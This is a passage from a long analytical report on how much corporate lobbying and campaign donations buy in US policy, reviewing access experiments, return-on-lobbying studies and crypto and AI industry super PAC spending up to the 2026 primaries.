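Kalla and Broockman avoided the problem of friendly donors by running an experiment. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, was supporting a bill in Congress to ban a chemical. It asked each of 191 House members, all from one party and none yet a cosponsor, to meet about a dozen of the group's local members. Everyone who would attend had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only some of the offices that.

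The researchers sorted the offices into sets of three with similar ideologies, voting records and districts. One randomly chosen office in each set received an email about a meeting with "local campaign donors", and the other two received one about "local constituents". The researchers kept the emails otherwise almost identical, and did not say in either version that anyone had given to the member in question.

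| Who agreed to meet | Told "constituents" (127 offices) | Told "donors" (64 offices) | Chance of such a gap if the label made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7% |
| The member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Any senior official, including the legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

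Calling people donors had little effect on whether they got a meeting, but made them much more likely to meet someone more senior. The second row compares only eight offices with three, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Shared ideology cannot explain it either, because the label was assigned at random.

The experiment does not show why offices responded this way. They might have hoped for donations, or assumed that donors knew more about policy or cared more about the bill. It also involved a liberal group rather than a company. Kalla and Broockman expect the effect to be at least as large for wealthy donors who hand over cheques in person. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

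In a different experiment, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent requests for public records to local governments in five states and found no evidence that officials treated donors better. The two experiments' results need not conflict, because officials have a legal duty to answer requests for records, while members of Congress can meet whomever they like.

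Even a meeting with a member of Congress may not change policy. Only nine legislators cosponsored CREDO's bill during the experiment, and the proportion was the same in both groups of offices. Several of the nine had never replied to the emails. The bill never came to a vote. With so few cosponsors, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect on policy.

Access still matters because a legislator's time is limited, and meetings with donors leave less of it for others. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying, argues that access has little value in itself but can lead to a role in drafting bills. If so, a modest gift could be very valuable to a company with a persuasive case or a ready-made amendment, but useless to a company that has neither.

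### Who wins when both sides lobby

Baumgartner and colleagues studied issues rather than legislators. They sampled organisations from lobbying reports, with the most active ones most likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the federal issue they had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side", and followed each issue for four years.

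Policy stayed the same on most of the issues, 68 of them after two years and 58 after four. When it did change, it usually changed a lot.

Money did not predict who won. The researchers compared organisations' success with their campaign contributions, lobbying spending, assets, membership and number of former officials, and no correlation reached 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47 percent of issues, and the side that spent more on lobbying won on 52 percent. Sides that included groups from *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies had no advantage either. This is evidence against the argument in Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) that a few entrenched groups sway policy even though spending as a whole cancels out.

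A side that stopped spending could still be harmed. Rich sides tended to face rich opponents, and only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. In Tullock's contest, two rivals who spend the same amount each win half the time, however strongly money affects the odds, but either would win less often if it spent less. Rich and poor groups also often joined forces. Telephone companies, for example, paid for a campaign against a telephone tax and recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to support it. Allies win or lose together, which weakens any link between one organisation's wealth and its success.

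The issues on which one side had far more resources suggest that money is better at preventing change than at causing it. Defenders of existing policy won six times out of seven when they had the advantage. When challengers had it, policy changed in five cases out of 12, about the same rate as on all issues with organised interests on both sides.

Baumgartner and colleagues also estimated the effect of relative resources while allowing for who else was involved. They compared a side at the 20th percentile of resource advantage with one at the 80th.

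| Side's aim | Chance of success within two years, 20th percentile | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Keep existing policy | 76% | 94% |
| Change policy | 17% | 32% |

Better-resourced challengers were almost twice as likely to succeed, but after four years their advantage had vanished, and the advantage for better-resourced defenders had shrunk. The White House mattered more. When the administration pushed for change, defenders' chance of keeping existing policy for two years fell from 88 percent to 29 percent.

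The study measures only new victories, and existing policy may already reflect old ones. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of student loans, on which banks earned fees while the federal government guaranteed repayment. The banks only needed to stop Congress from changing the system. A company in that position can get a lot from a small political budget. In a new industry such as AI, where few federal rules exist, companies that oppose regulation have this advantage over those that want it.

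### Tracing lobbyists' words

More recently, researchers have checked whether lobbyists' words reappear in official texts. *Fundraising for Favors?* (2018) used plagiarism software to compare lobby groups' letters to a Senate committee with the amendments its members introduced, and found some identical language. Matches were more likely when the group had hosted a fundraising event for the senator, even after accounting for their ideological agreement and the group's campaign contributions. This comes closer than the voting studies to showing what a company might get for its money. But an amendment can fail, and a senator may let a group host a fundraiser because they already work together.

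As with votes, it is hard to tell whether contributions make the text of bills more favourable to donors or favourable bills attract contributions. Flaxman (2023) scored House health bills by their similarity to model bills from a group associated with PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association. Legislators whose record was one standard deviation more favourable to PhRMA received 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations more from its PAC in the next Congress. One standard deviation more money preceded a record that was only 0.01 to 0.12 standard deviations more favourable. The evidence that money follows helpful legislation is therefore stronger than the evidence that money produces it.

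Influence on federal agencies is easier to trace, because they publish a proposed rule, invite comments and then publish the final version. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026 and used language models to match them to individual provisions.

| Comments matched to | Agency used the comment's wording | Agency used its substance in other words |
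|---|---|---|
| Provisions that the agency modified | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| Provisions that the agency added | 26% | 32% |

Human reviewers upheld 80 percent of a sample of the cases in the first column, so the true rates there are probably closer to 9 and 21 percent. The table also leaves out comments on provisions that the agency kept or dropped. Agencies used the wording of 74 percent of the comments they said they agreed with, but they may have been planning some of those changes anyway.

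These rates cover everyone who comments, including unions and private citizens, so they show that agencies listen to comments but not that they favour companies. The best-known evidence that agencies favour companies is older. According to Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), Yackee and Yackee found that comments from business influenced the content of final rules and other comments did not. Companies may have an advantage because they can pay for the kind of argument agencies must answer. Spangher and colleagues found that 63 percent of industry comments were mainly about economic costs and 67 percent of law firms' comments were mainly about legal authority, while individuals' comments were spread over many concerns. Formal comments don't count as lobbying under the disclosure law, so what companies spend on them is also missing from the spending records.

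Other studies of rules suggest less influence. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). Fan and Yao tracked individual requirements, such as deadlines and reporting duties, in Environmental Protection Agency rules. The agency revised 69 percent of the requirements that drew five or more commenters, compared with 51.5 percent of the others. But when they compared requirements within the same rule, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Most revisions were to requirements that nobody had commented on.

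When Fan and Yao checked the changes by hand, they also found that software measuring text similarity could not reliably tell changes of substance from changes of phrasing. Organisations supplied most of the comments on 87 percent of the heavily discussed requirements that the agency merely reworded, but on only 57 percent of those it changed in substance. One would expect the opposite if companies were dictating the rules, although Fan and Yao had to guess from the comments' titles which ones came from organisations.

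Text tracing has so far found little sign that state AI bills were copied from a common source. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper on more than 600 state bills, found that copying between states was rare and mostly confined to definitions. Definitions can matter a great deal, though, because they determine which companies a law covers. Text tracing would also miss a lobbyist who wrote a new draft for each state or persuaded a legislator not to introduce a bill.

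## What lobbying and donations earn

Tracing a company's words into a law or a rule does not show what the change was worth. Other studies estimate in dollars what companies gained and compare it with what they spent. The estimates range from no measurable gain to $220 for every dollar spent, mostly because the studies rest on different assumptions about what would have happened without the spending.

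### The 22,000 percent return

The best-known estimate of the return on lobbying comes from a tax break in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004. The United States then taxed companies' foreign profits at up to 35 percent, but only when they brought the money home, so many left it abroad. For one year, the Act taxed only 15 percent of the money they brought back, which cut the top rate to 5.25 percent. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) found that companies that lobbied for the break saved more than $220 in tax for each dollar they spent on lobbying.

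Researchers can rarely do this sum, because tax returns are confidential. Here, companies disclosed in audited accounts how much they had brought home. A blog post, *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009), quotes the figures from the paper:

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Money brought home by 476 companies | $298 billion |
| Part brought home by the 93 that had lobbied | $208 billion |
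| Tax those 93 companies saved | $62.5 billion |
| What they spent on lobbying | $282.7 million |
| Saving per dollar of lobbying | $221 |

The $62.5 billion saving is about 30 percent of $208 billion, with 30 percent being roughly the gap between the old tax rate and the new one. This figure is too large, because without the law few companies would have paid 35 percent. They would have left much of the money abroad and paid nothing on it for the time being. The law gave them cheap access to their own cash. That access must have been worth a lot, since several companies borrowed to bring money home, but it was probably worth less than $62.5 billion.

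The calculation also assumes that Congress would have rejected the tax break if nobody had lobbied for it. If lobbying raised the law's chances by q, the expected return is only

q × $62.5 billion / $282.7 million = $221 × q

for each dollar. An increase from 50 to 60 percent would give $22. The companies would have broken even if their lobbying had raised the law's chances by less than half a percentage point.

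Congress had other reasons to act. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) describes how the World Trade Organization ruled against an American export subsidy and the European Union began imposing tariffs in response. Repealing the subsidy would save the Treasury about $50 billion, and with an election coming, companies competed to suggest how to use the money. Exporters with few foreign profits also got a tax break, a different one that they had asked for.

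Whatever the companies achieved together, the average is little help in judging whether any one of them should have lobbied. The other 383 companies brought home $90 billion and saved about $27 billion without lobbying for the break. According to The Christian Science Monitor (2009), the drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million lobbying for it and gained more than $2 billion. But the law would probably have passed without Lilly's help, and Lilly would then have saved the same amount without spending anything on lobbying.

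### Counting only the winners

Alexander and colleagues chose to study a tax break that became law. In 2011 a coalition that included Apple, Google and Microsoft lobbied for a second tax break of the same kind. It spent $380,000 in the first nine months of that year on two firms with eight lobbyists, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2011). Chen and colleagues put its total spending at $760,000 by March 2012, when it gave up without getting the tax break.

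Adding that $760,000 to the cost of the 2004 campaign hardly changes the return. But an average return would have to include every losing campaign, and nobody has a full list. If companies lost nine equally expensive campaigns for each one they won, the average return would be $22 per dollar spent, even if lobbying were entirely responsible for the win. Stephen Mazza, who co-wrote the study, told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether the 2004 return was typical.

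Some political defeats cost companies much more than they spent on lobbying. *The Returns to Lobbying on Trade Policy* looked at companies that had lobbied for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that Donald Trump opposed. Their shares fell by 1.68 percent when Trump unexpectedly won the 2016 election. This drop shows that the agreement was valuable to them, but not that their lobbying had made it more likely.

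### Better comparisons

Chen and colleagues tested whether companies that increased their political spending more also brought more money home from abroad under the 2004 tax break. They compared the political spending of about 510 companies with foreign operations in 2003 and 2004 with the two years before. For the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32.35 million in tax savings, about a seventh of the earlier ratio.

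Companies with the most money abroad had the most reason to lobby, so in a simple comparison, their large savings would look like a reward for lobbying. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using the ideology of each company's main ally in Congress, the member its PAC had given the most money to in 2001 and 2002. They reasoned that a company with a very conservative ally needed to lobby less because that ally already favoured lower taxes. The ally's ideology should therefore affect how much the company lobbied without directly affecting how much money it brought home.

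This may not solve the problem, because industries that are close to conservative politicians may also keep unusually large or small profits abroad. And every company with foreign profits could use the tax break, so lobbying harder did not entitle a company to a bigger one. It is hard to see how an extra $1 million of lobbying by one company could have saved that company an extra $32 million. Chen and colleagues treat their figure as an upper bound.

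They also found that an extra $100,000 of PAC contributions was associated with $15.64 million in savings, or $156 per dollar. If another dollar really returned that much, PACs should have given the legal maximum everywhere, but few did. More likely, companies increase their donations and lobbying together, so each appears to produce the effects of both.

Universities are easier to study because Congress used to set aside money for named universities in grants called earmarks. A university that lobbied for its own earmark did not have to share it. De Figueiredo and Silverman found in 2006 that the return on lobbying depended on whether a university had a representative on the relevant committee of Congress. If the finding holds, many universities could be right not to lobby, even though those with a representative on the committee did well from it. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private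 Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, objects that De Figueiredo and Silverman assume a university would have received nothing without lobbying, which probably inflates their estimate of the return. They also assume that universities do not compete for the same money.

Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009) studied companies' taxes across many industries, rather than one famous lobbying victory. For the average company that lobbied, each additional dollar of lobbying was associated with $6 to $20 in new tax benefits, according to *Political Contributions and Their Effect on Shareholders* (2012), a report by the consultancy Sonecon. That is far below 220, but still more than an additional dollar should earn if a company is already spending the right amount. However, a company may hire better tax advisers when it hires more lobbyists, and the advisers may account for much of the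 tax benefit.

### Hundreds of energy policies, most of which failed

Kang avoided looking only at successes by including policies that failed. She identified 538 energy policies that members of Congress introduced in 2007 and 2008, of which 45 became law. She followed policies rather than whole bills because a policy can move from one bill to another. A tax credit for solar energy, for example, was in an energy bill that failed, and then became law as part of the 2008 bank bailout.

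Kang sorted the main energy companies and associations into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. Of the policies that all four lobbied on, 23 percent became law, compared with less than 1 percent of the rest. This difference may overstate the effect of lobbying, because lobbyists have little reason to work on a bill that is unlikely to pass and may have chosen the policies with the best chances.

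To separate the two, Kang built a model of how coalitions choose. Each one decides whether to lobby on a policy, which has a fixed cost, and then how much to spend. The policy's chance of becoming law is

p = (π + F) / (1 + F + A)

where π is its chance without any lobbying, F measures the supporters' lobbying and A the opponents'. A coalition that spends s adds an amount proportional to s^0.29 to its side, so doubling its spending adds only about 22 percent to its effect.

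Lobbying reports do not show how much a coalition spent on each policy. To estimate this, Kang assumed that coalitions spend until the last dollar brings one dollar in expected benefit. She then looked for the values that best matched which policies passed, who lobbied on them, and how much each coalition spent in total.

She found that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of only 0.054 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.021 to 0.415. Yet the average net return was between 137 and 152 percent, depending on the coalition, so a coalition got back roughly $2.40 to $2.50 for each dollar it spent.

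The two results are compatible because the policies were so valuable. If a policy is worth $500 million to a coalition, raising its chances by 0.05 percentage points is worth $250,000. If the coalition spent $100,000 to do so, its net return would be 150 percent.

The same calculation removes most of Tullock's gap for the oil and gas coalition. In an article for the London School of Economics, Kang estimates that the policies were worth over $400 billion in total to large oil companies. The coalition spent about $73 million lobbying on them, so it had roughly $5,500 at stake for each dollar spent. But 0.05 percent of $400 billion is $200 million, which is less than three dollars for each dollar spent.

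This is the most direct evidence that companies spend little because money does little, but it rests partly on assuming that conclusion. Kang's model requires every coalition to be spending the right amount, so when a coalition spends little on something valuable, the model implies that more money would not have helped. If the coalition was making a mistake, or its members were relying on each other to pay, the model would underestimate what lobbying can do.

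Kang could partly check the model's estimates of what the policies were worth, but not its estimate of the effect of lobbying. For 27 of the policies, the bill specified how much the government would spend, and the average was $736 million. Most of these policies were for renewable energy, and the model's estimates for policies that directly affected the renewables coalition averaged $770 million, so the values look reasonable. The model also predicts that 5 percent of the 78 policies nobody lobbied on would pass, but none did.

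Opponents of a policy may get more for their money than supporters. In Kang's estimates, a lone supporter who spends $3 million raises a policy's chances of passing by at most 0.05 percentage points, while a lone opponent can lower them by up to 1.2 points. This gap fits the advantage that Baumgartner and colleagues found for defenders of existing policy, but it disappears when Kang uses a different formula for those chances. She also cannot measure lobbying that stops anyone from introducing a policy.

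### One very large bill

An average over hundreds of obscure provisions can hide a few cases where lobbying mattered a lot. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied a likely case, the Waxman-Markey bill of 2009 and 2010, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade emission permits. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, according to Fernandez (2019), *First-of-its-kind study quantifies the effects of political lobbying*.

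Meng and Rode first estimated which companies would gain or lose from the policy. They used a prediction market, where people bet on whether the policy would pass, and took the price of a bet as an estimate of the policy's chances. For example, if those chances fell by ten percentage points on a day when a coal company's shares rose by 1 percent more than expected, certain passage would have cost the company about 10 percent of its value. Meng and Rode repeated this comparison for publicly listed companies and matched the results with the companies' lobbying.

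Meng and Rode then modeled the lobbying as a contest between companies that expected to gain from the bill and companies that expected to lose. Those that expected to lose lobbied more effectively, and overall, lobbying reduced the bill's chances from 55 to 42 percent. They estimated that this lower chance of a climate policy amounted to $60 billion in expected climate damage, in 2018 dollars.

An earlier draft, which Rode summarises, gave a reduction of up to 12 percentage points in the bill's chances and a cost of $45 billion. The estimated effect on the bill's chances barely changed between versions, but the value of each percentage point rose from about $3.8 billion to $4.6 billion, at least partly because of inflation. The draft also put companies' average return on lobbying at more than 400 percent.

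A reduction of 13 percentage points is about 240 times the average effect Kang found, but companies spent far more on this bill than on a typical energy policy. If four opponents had each spent a quarter of the $700 million, their spending would, by Kang's formula, have lowered the bill's chances from 55 percent to about 48. This calculation applies the formula to budgets much larger than those she studied, and counts supporters' spending as opposition. Still, it suggests that the two studies' findings differ less than their headline numbers.

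The 55 percent figure is the weakest part of the study. It depends on the contest model, because nobody observed what the bill's chances would have been without lobbying. The values for each company are also uncertain, because share prices were reacting to a financial crisis at the same time.

If the estimate is even roughly right, companies' returns are a poor guide to how much lobbying matters to everyone else. A company compares what it spends on lobbying with its own gains, and has no reason to count the damage to other people. A return of 400 percent is excellent but not absurd, while the estimated $60 billion in damage is more than 80 times what companies spent on the bill.

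### Do donors gain when their candidate wins?

Campaign contributions look less profitable than lobbying. The energy industry gave nearly $1 million to Donald Trump's campaign, and his decisions as president in 2017 favoured the industry. But Trump had supported it from the start, and as the economist Jörg Spenkuch pointed out to Kellogg Insight (2017), nobody knows what he would have done without the money.

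Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch avoided this problem in a 2020 study by looking at close elections. When a few votes decide a race, luck largely determines who wins, so companies that backed the narrow winner should be similar to those that backed the narrow loser, except that their candidate is now in office. If contributions buy favours, the winner's donors should become more valuable, but on average they did not.

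The Public Affairs Council, a trade body, welcomed the result in *No PAC Money Quid Pro Quo*. It noted that the study had limited data from after *Citizens United* but found no benefit to donors in those races either.

The study is strong evidence against enormous returns. If a $10,000 contribution earned as much per dollar as the sugar estimate implies, it would bring in $260 million, or 2.6 percent of the value of a $10 billion company, which investors would notice. But a return of $100 on the dollar would bring in only $1 million, or 0.01 percent of the company's value, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary movements in its share price. The comparison would also miss any influence a company had over both candidates, as companies do in Chamon and Kaplan's model.

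Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, used a similar method and got a very different answer. He looked at close special elections, which fill seats vacated between regular elections, and found that donors to winners did better than donors to losers by 1.7 to 6.8 percent of their value. For a $10 billion company, that is at least $170 million for a connection to one member of Congress, which is hard to believe. Special elections are rare, so a few unusual companies could strongly affect the result.

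Investors do not generally seem to think political contributions are very valuable. In *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Campaign Contributions*, Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda (2004) looked at how large donors' share prices moved when campaign finance law changed. They had expected to find that contributions were very profitable, but investors did not treat them that way.

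The clearest gains come from Brazil. *The Spoils of Victory* (2015) found that public works companies that gave to a candidate from the ruling party received extra contracts worth at least 14 times their contribution if the candidate won. Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto (2026), in *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections*, also found that companies connected to the winner of a close mayoral race got more contracts. But at a profit margin of 7 percent, contracts worth 14 times the contribution would only just repay it, and only if the candidate won.

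### Tariff exemptions

The strongest recent American evidence comes from the tariffs that the first Trump administration imposed on Chinese goods from 2018. Importers could apply to exempt particular products, so officials made thousands of separate decisions that researchers can compare. An exemption covered the product, so any company that imported it could benefit, even if it had not applied.

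In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024) examined 7,015 applications for tariff exemptions, of which officials approved 14.6 percent. They measured each company's political spending, relative to its size, in the 2016 election cycle, before anyone knew about the tariffs. The table shows how the chance of approval changed when spending was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between companies.

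| Type of spending | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Contributions to Republicans | +3.94 percentage points |
| Contributions to Democrats | −3.40 percentage points |
| Lobbying | +2.15 percentage points |

Approval raised the median company's market value by about $51 million, so a 3.94 percentage point higher chance of approval was worth about $2 million per application. Fotak and colleagues estimate that without political spending, officials would have approved about 930 applications instead of 1,024. At $51 million each, the extra 94 approvals were worth about $4.8 billion, compared with the $57 billion that Fotak and colleagues give as the value of all the approvals.

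Lobbying may have helped because lobbyists told officials which exemptions were deserved, but that does not easily explain why giving to Democrats hurt a company's chances. Investors also seem to have expected favouritism. When a company that had looked unlikely to win an exemption got one, its shares rose by about 2 percent, but shares did not rise when approval had already looked likely.

However, Fotak and colleagues found no link between contributions and exemptions from the steel and aluminium tariffs of the same period, which a different department handled with oversight from an inspector general. Merit also mattered for the tariffs on Chinese goods, where applications that met the official criteria did better.

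Yan (2025), in *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process*, takes a more favourable view of lobbying on the same tariffs. In her model of 50,000 requests, companies lobby to show officials how much harm a tariff would do, which leads to a lower tariff overall. Her model could be right about lobbying even if Fotak and colleagues are right about contributions.

The punishment for giving to Democrats may help explain why companies give so little. Suppose both parties would reward their own donors and punish the other's in this way, and a company must choose one before an election that either is equally likely to win. Backing the winner raises its chance of an exemption by 3.94 percentage points, and backing the loser lowers it by 3.40. On average the company gains only 0.27 points, worth about $140,000 per application, compared with $2 million if it knew who would win.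 Giving to both parties reduces the risk but also cancels out most of the benefit.

Returns on lobbying may be hard to measure separately from a company's other connections. *Long-Term Political Connections and the Returns to Corporate Lobbying* (Andrieu and Cutinelli-Rendina, 2026) found that companies lobby the committees of legislators they have donated to. When a legislator moves to a new committee, the companies keep giving and start lobbying on the new committee's subjects. Some of what lobbying seems to earn may therefore be a return on years of donations.

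Huneeus and Kim (2018), in *The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, found that a 10 percent increase in lobbying raises a company's revenue by 3 percent. For a company with $10 billion in revenue and a $1 million lobbying budget, another $100,000 would bring in $300 million, which seems implausibly high. Huneeus and Kim estimated the effect from changes in the committee assignments of politicians who represent areas near a company's headquarters. But a local politician who joins a powerful committee may help the company whether or not it lobbies more.

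### How the estimates compare

| Study | Design | Estimate | Type of return | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | Tax saved under one law, divided by lobbying | $220 per dollar | Average, for a group | Credits lobbying with the whole law and ignores failed campaigns |
| Chen and colleagues | Same law, using allies' ideology | $32 per dollar | Marginal, as an upper bound | Companies that did not lobby got the same tax break |
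| De Figueiredo and Silverman | University earmarks | Depends on committee representation | Return to each university | Assumes no earmarks without lobbying |
| Richter and colleagues | Taxes and lobbying across industries | $6 to $20 per dollar | Marginal | Other tax planning may explain the savings |
| Kang | Model of 538 energy policies | 137–152% | Average, with the marginal return set to break even | Assumes that coalitions spend the right amount |
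| Meng and Rode (draft) | Prediction market and contest model for one bill | Over 400% | Average, per company | Chances without lobbying come from the model |
| Fowler and colleagues | Close elections | No systematic gain | Value of a supported candidate's victory | Too imprecise to detect moderate returns |
| Akey | Close special elections | 1.7–6.8% of company value | Value of backing the winner, not the loser | Few elections |
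| Fotak and colleagues | Tariff exemptions | +3.94 or −3.40 percentage points, depending on the party | Change in the chance of a $51 million gain | Companies choose how much to give |

The lower estimates generally come from studies that include failures or allow for what would have happened anyway. None of the better studies supports a return near 22,000 percent, but several support returns well above what a company could earn on an ordinary investment.

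### How high returns and low spending fit together

In Kang's model, as in Tullock's contest, a high average return does not mean a company should spend more. The table applies her formula to a policy that is worth $500 million to its only supporter and would have almost no chance without lobbying.

| Spending | Rise in the policy's chances | Value of that rise | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 percentage points | $25,000 | $24,000 |
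| $16,000 | 0.011 points | $55,000 | $39,000 |
| $66,000 | 0.017 points | $83,000 | $17,000 |
| $3 million | 0.050 points | $250,000 | −$2.75 million |

The supporter does best by spending about $16,000. It then gets back about $3.40 for each dollar on average, but another dollar would bring back no more than it cost. The same is true of a policy worth $5 billion. The supporter would spend more on it, but its average return at the best budget would still be about 3.5 to one. (Kang's own returns are lower because they also subtract the fixed cost of starting to lobby.)

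A ratio of 220 to one is much harder to explain this way. If companies were spending the right amount and still averaged that return, doubling their lobbying would have increased its effect by only about 0.3 percent. Free-riding is a better explanation. Lilly received about 2 percent of all the savings from the 2004 tax break. If another dollar of lobbying had saved the companies $30 in total, Lilly's share would have been 67 cents, so Lilly would have lost money by spending it.

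Low spending is reassuring in Kang's example because even $3 million barely changes the policy's chances. In the Lilly example, influence is cheap, but companies don't buy more of it because they free-ride on each other's spending.

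## Election spending by the crypto and AI industries

In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $130 million on congressional elections, and the next year Congress passed a law the industry wanted. AI investors and executives copied crypto's methods in 2026 with much less success. Crypto groups often cite how many of their candidates win, which is weak evidence that the money worked.

### The Fairshake model

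Fairshake is a super PAC with a Republican affiliate, Defend American Jobs, and a Democratic one, Protect Progress. A handful of donors supplied most of its money. In mid-2024, the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz each gave it $25 million within days of each other (Rowe 2024). Public Citizen found that four of the eight companies funding crypto super PACs had settled cases with, or were facing charges from, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

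Fairshake's best-known early target was Katie Porter, a Democratic House member running for the Senate in California. Fairshake spent $10 million against her before the March 2024 primary. It attacked her fundraising in a video ad and accused her of taking money from banks, drug companies and oil companies. Porter had criticised the energy used in crypto mining but was otherwise not an outspoken critic of the industry, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024). Fairshake may therefore have targeted her partly to get the attention of other politicians.

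Porter lost, though perhaps not because of Fairshake. California sends the top two primary candidates to the general election regardless of party, and her Democratic rival Adam Schiff had helped a Republican take second place. Sumability's *Crypto Industry Spends Big Attacking Critics, Boosts Allies in 2024 Races* mentions analysts who thought this may have mattered more than Fairshake's ads.

Fairshake mostly kept crypto out of its advertising. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that it aimed some online ads against Porter at crypto owners, but the industry's ads in the main battleground races that autumn avoided the subject altogether, according to Fortune (2024). The largest campaign was in Ohio, where Fairshake spent $40 million to replace Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of crypto who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, with the Republican Bernie Moreno. Molly White's *I’m launching Tech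 Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* describes ads that promised manufacturing jobs and attacked illegal immigration. White is an independent researcher who tracks both industries' political money and strongly disapproves of it.

Brown lost, and Fairshake took credit. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Fairshake later claimed that 91 percent of the candidates it backed had won. Its ads had been about jobs and immigration, but politicians in Washington knew that the crypto industry had paid for them.

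### What Congress did afterwards

In 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Moreno voted for it. By White's count, the new administration also dropped or paused at least 21 investigations and enforcement actions against crypto companies.

Fairshake's spending may have had little to do with any of this. Congress was already becoming more favorable to the industry before the 2024 general election. That May it passed a measure on how banks hold crypto for customers, which President Biden vetoed days before Coinbase announced its $25 million gift. Porter had already lost by then, however, and her defeat may have influenced some members' votes. Brown, a Democrat in a state that Donald Trump won easily, might have lost anyway.

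It is even harder to credit Fairshake with ending the investigations, because the president's appointees dropped them, not Congress. Crypto and AI companies and their executives had given Trump hundreds of millions of dollars in campaign contributions. White also estimates that many of the same companies enriched him personally by more than $1 billion through his crypto ventures. Measuring Fairshake's effect would require separating it from the effects of those payments and the change of president.

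### Two AI networks and Meta's committees

The AI industry copied Fairshake closely. Josh Vlasto, a longtime adviser to Fairshake, co-leads Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025. Chris Lehane, now an executive at OpenAI, helped set up both groups, and Andreessen Horowitz funds both. Like Fairshake, Leading the Future has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. By spring 2026, White had found seven races in which American Mission and Fairshake's Republican affiliate both spent money, always on the same candidate.

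Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman also funds, wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started some months later to oppose it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, co-leads Public First, which also has an arm for each party: Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values. Carson told Newsday that Public First had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic made its first $20 million gift. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the non-profit that received its money from spending it on elections. This condition probably matters less than it seems, because a gift that pays for other work lets the group spend more of its remaining money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave the network $1 million.

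Both networks make some of their money hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future paid more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Public First's non-profit arm does not have to name its donors.

Meta has mostly stayed out of this fight. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Meta funds its own super PACs to influence AI policy in Texas and California, and that Meta and Google both back another super PAC active in California's legislative races. Totals for congressional races therefore leave out much of Meta's spending.

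The first big test was the Illinois primaries in March 2026, where most of the money came from the crypto industry. Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who still won the Democratic nomination for the Senate. In one House primary, Think Big spent over $1 million supporting the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., and Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1 million against him; he lost to Donna Miller. Brown (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* that both AI groups opposed progressives who wanted fairly heavy regulation, so Public First does not always back the candidate who would regulate most. As in 2024, the ads rarely mentioned the industries that paid for them.

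There was good reason not to mention AI in the ads. AI was unpopular, but it ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, according to a survey cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). An ad about AI was unlikely to win many votes, and might remind people that they disliked the industry paying for it.

### The race in New York's 12th district

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, in one of the richest and most Democratic districts in the country. He had written the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. Leading the Future had opposed his original bill but accepted the weaker version that became law.

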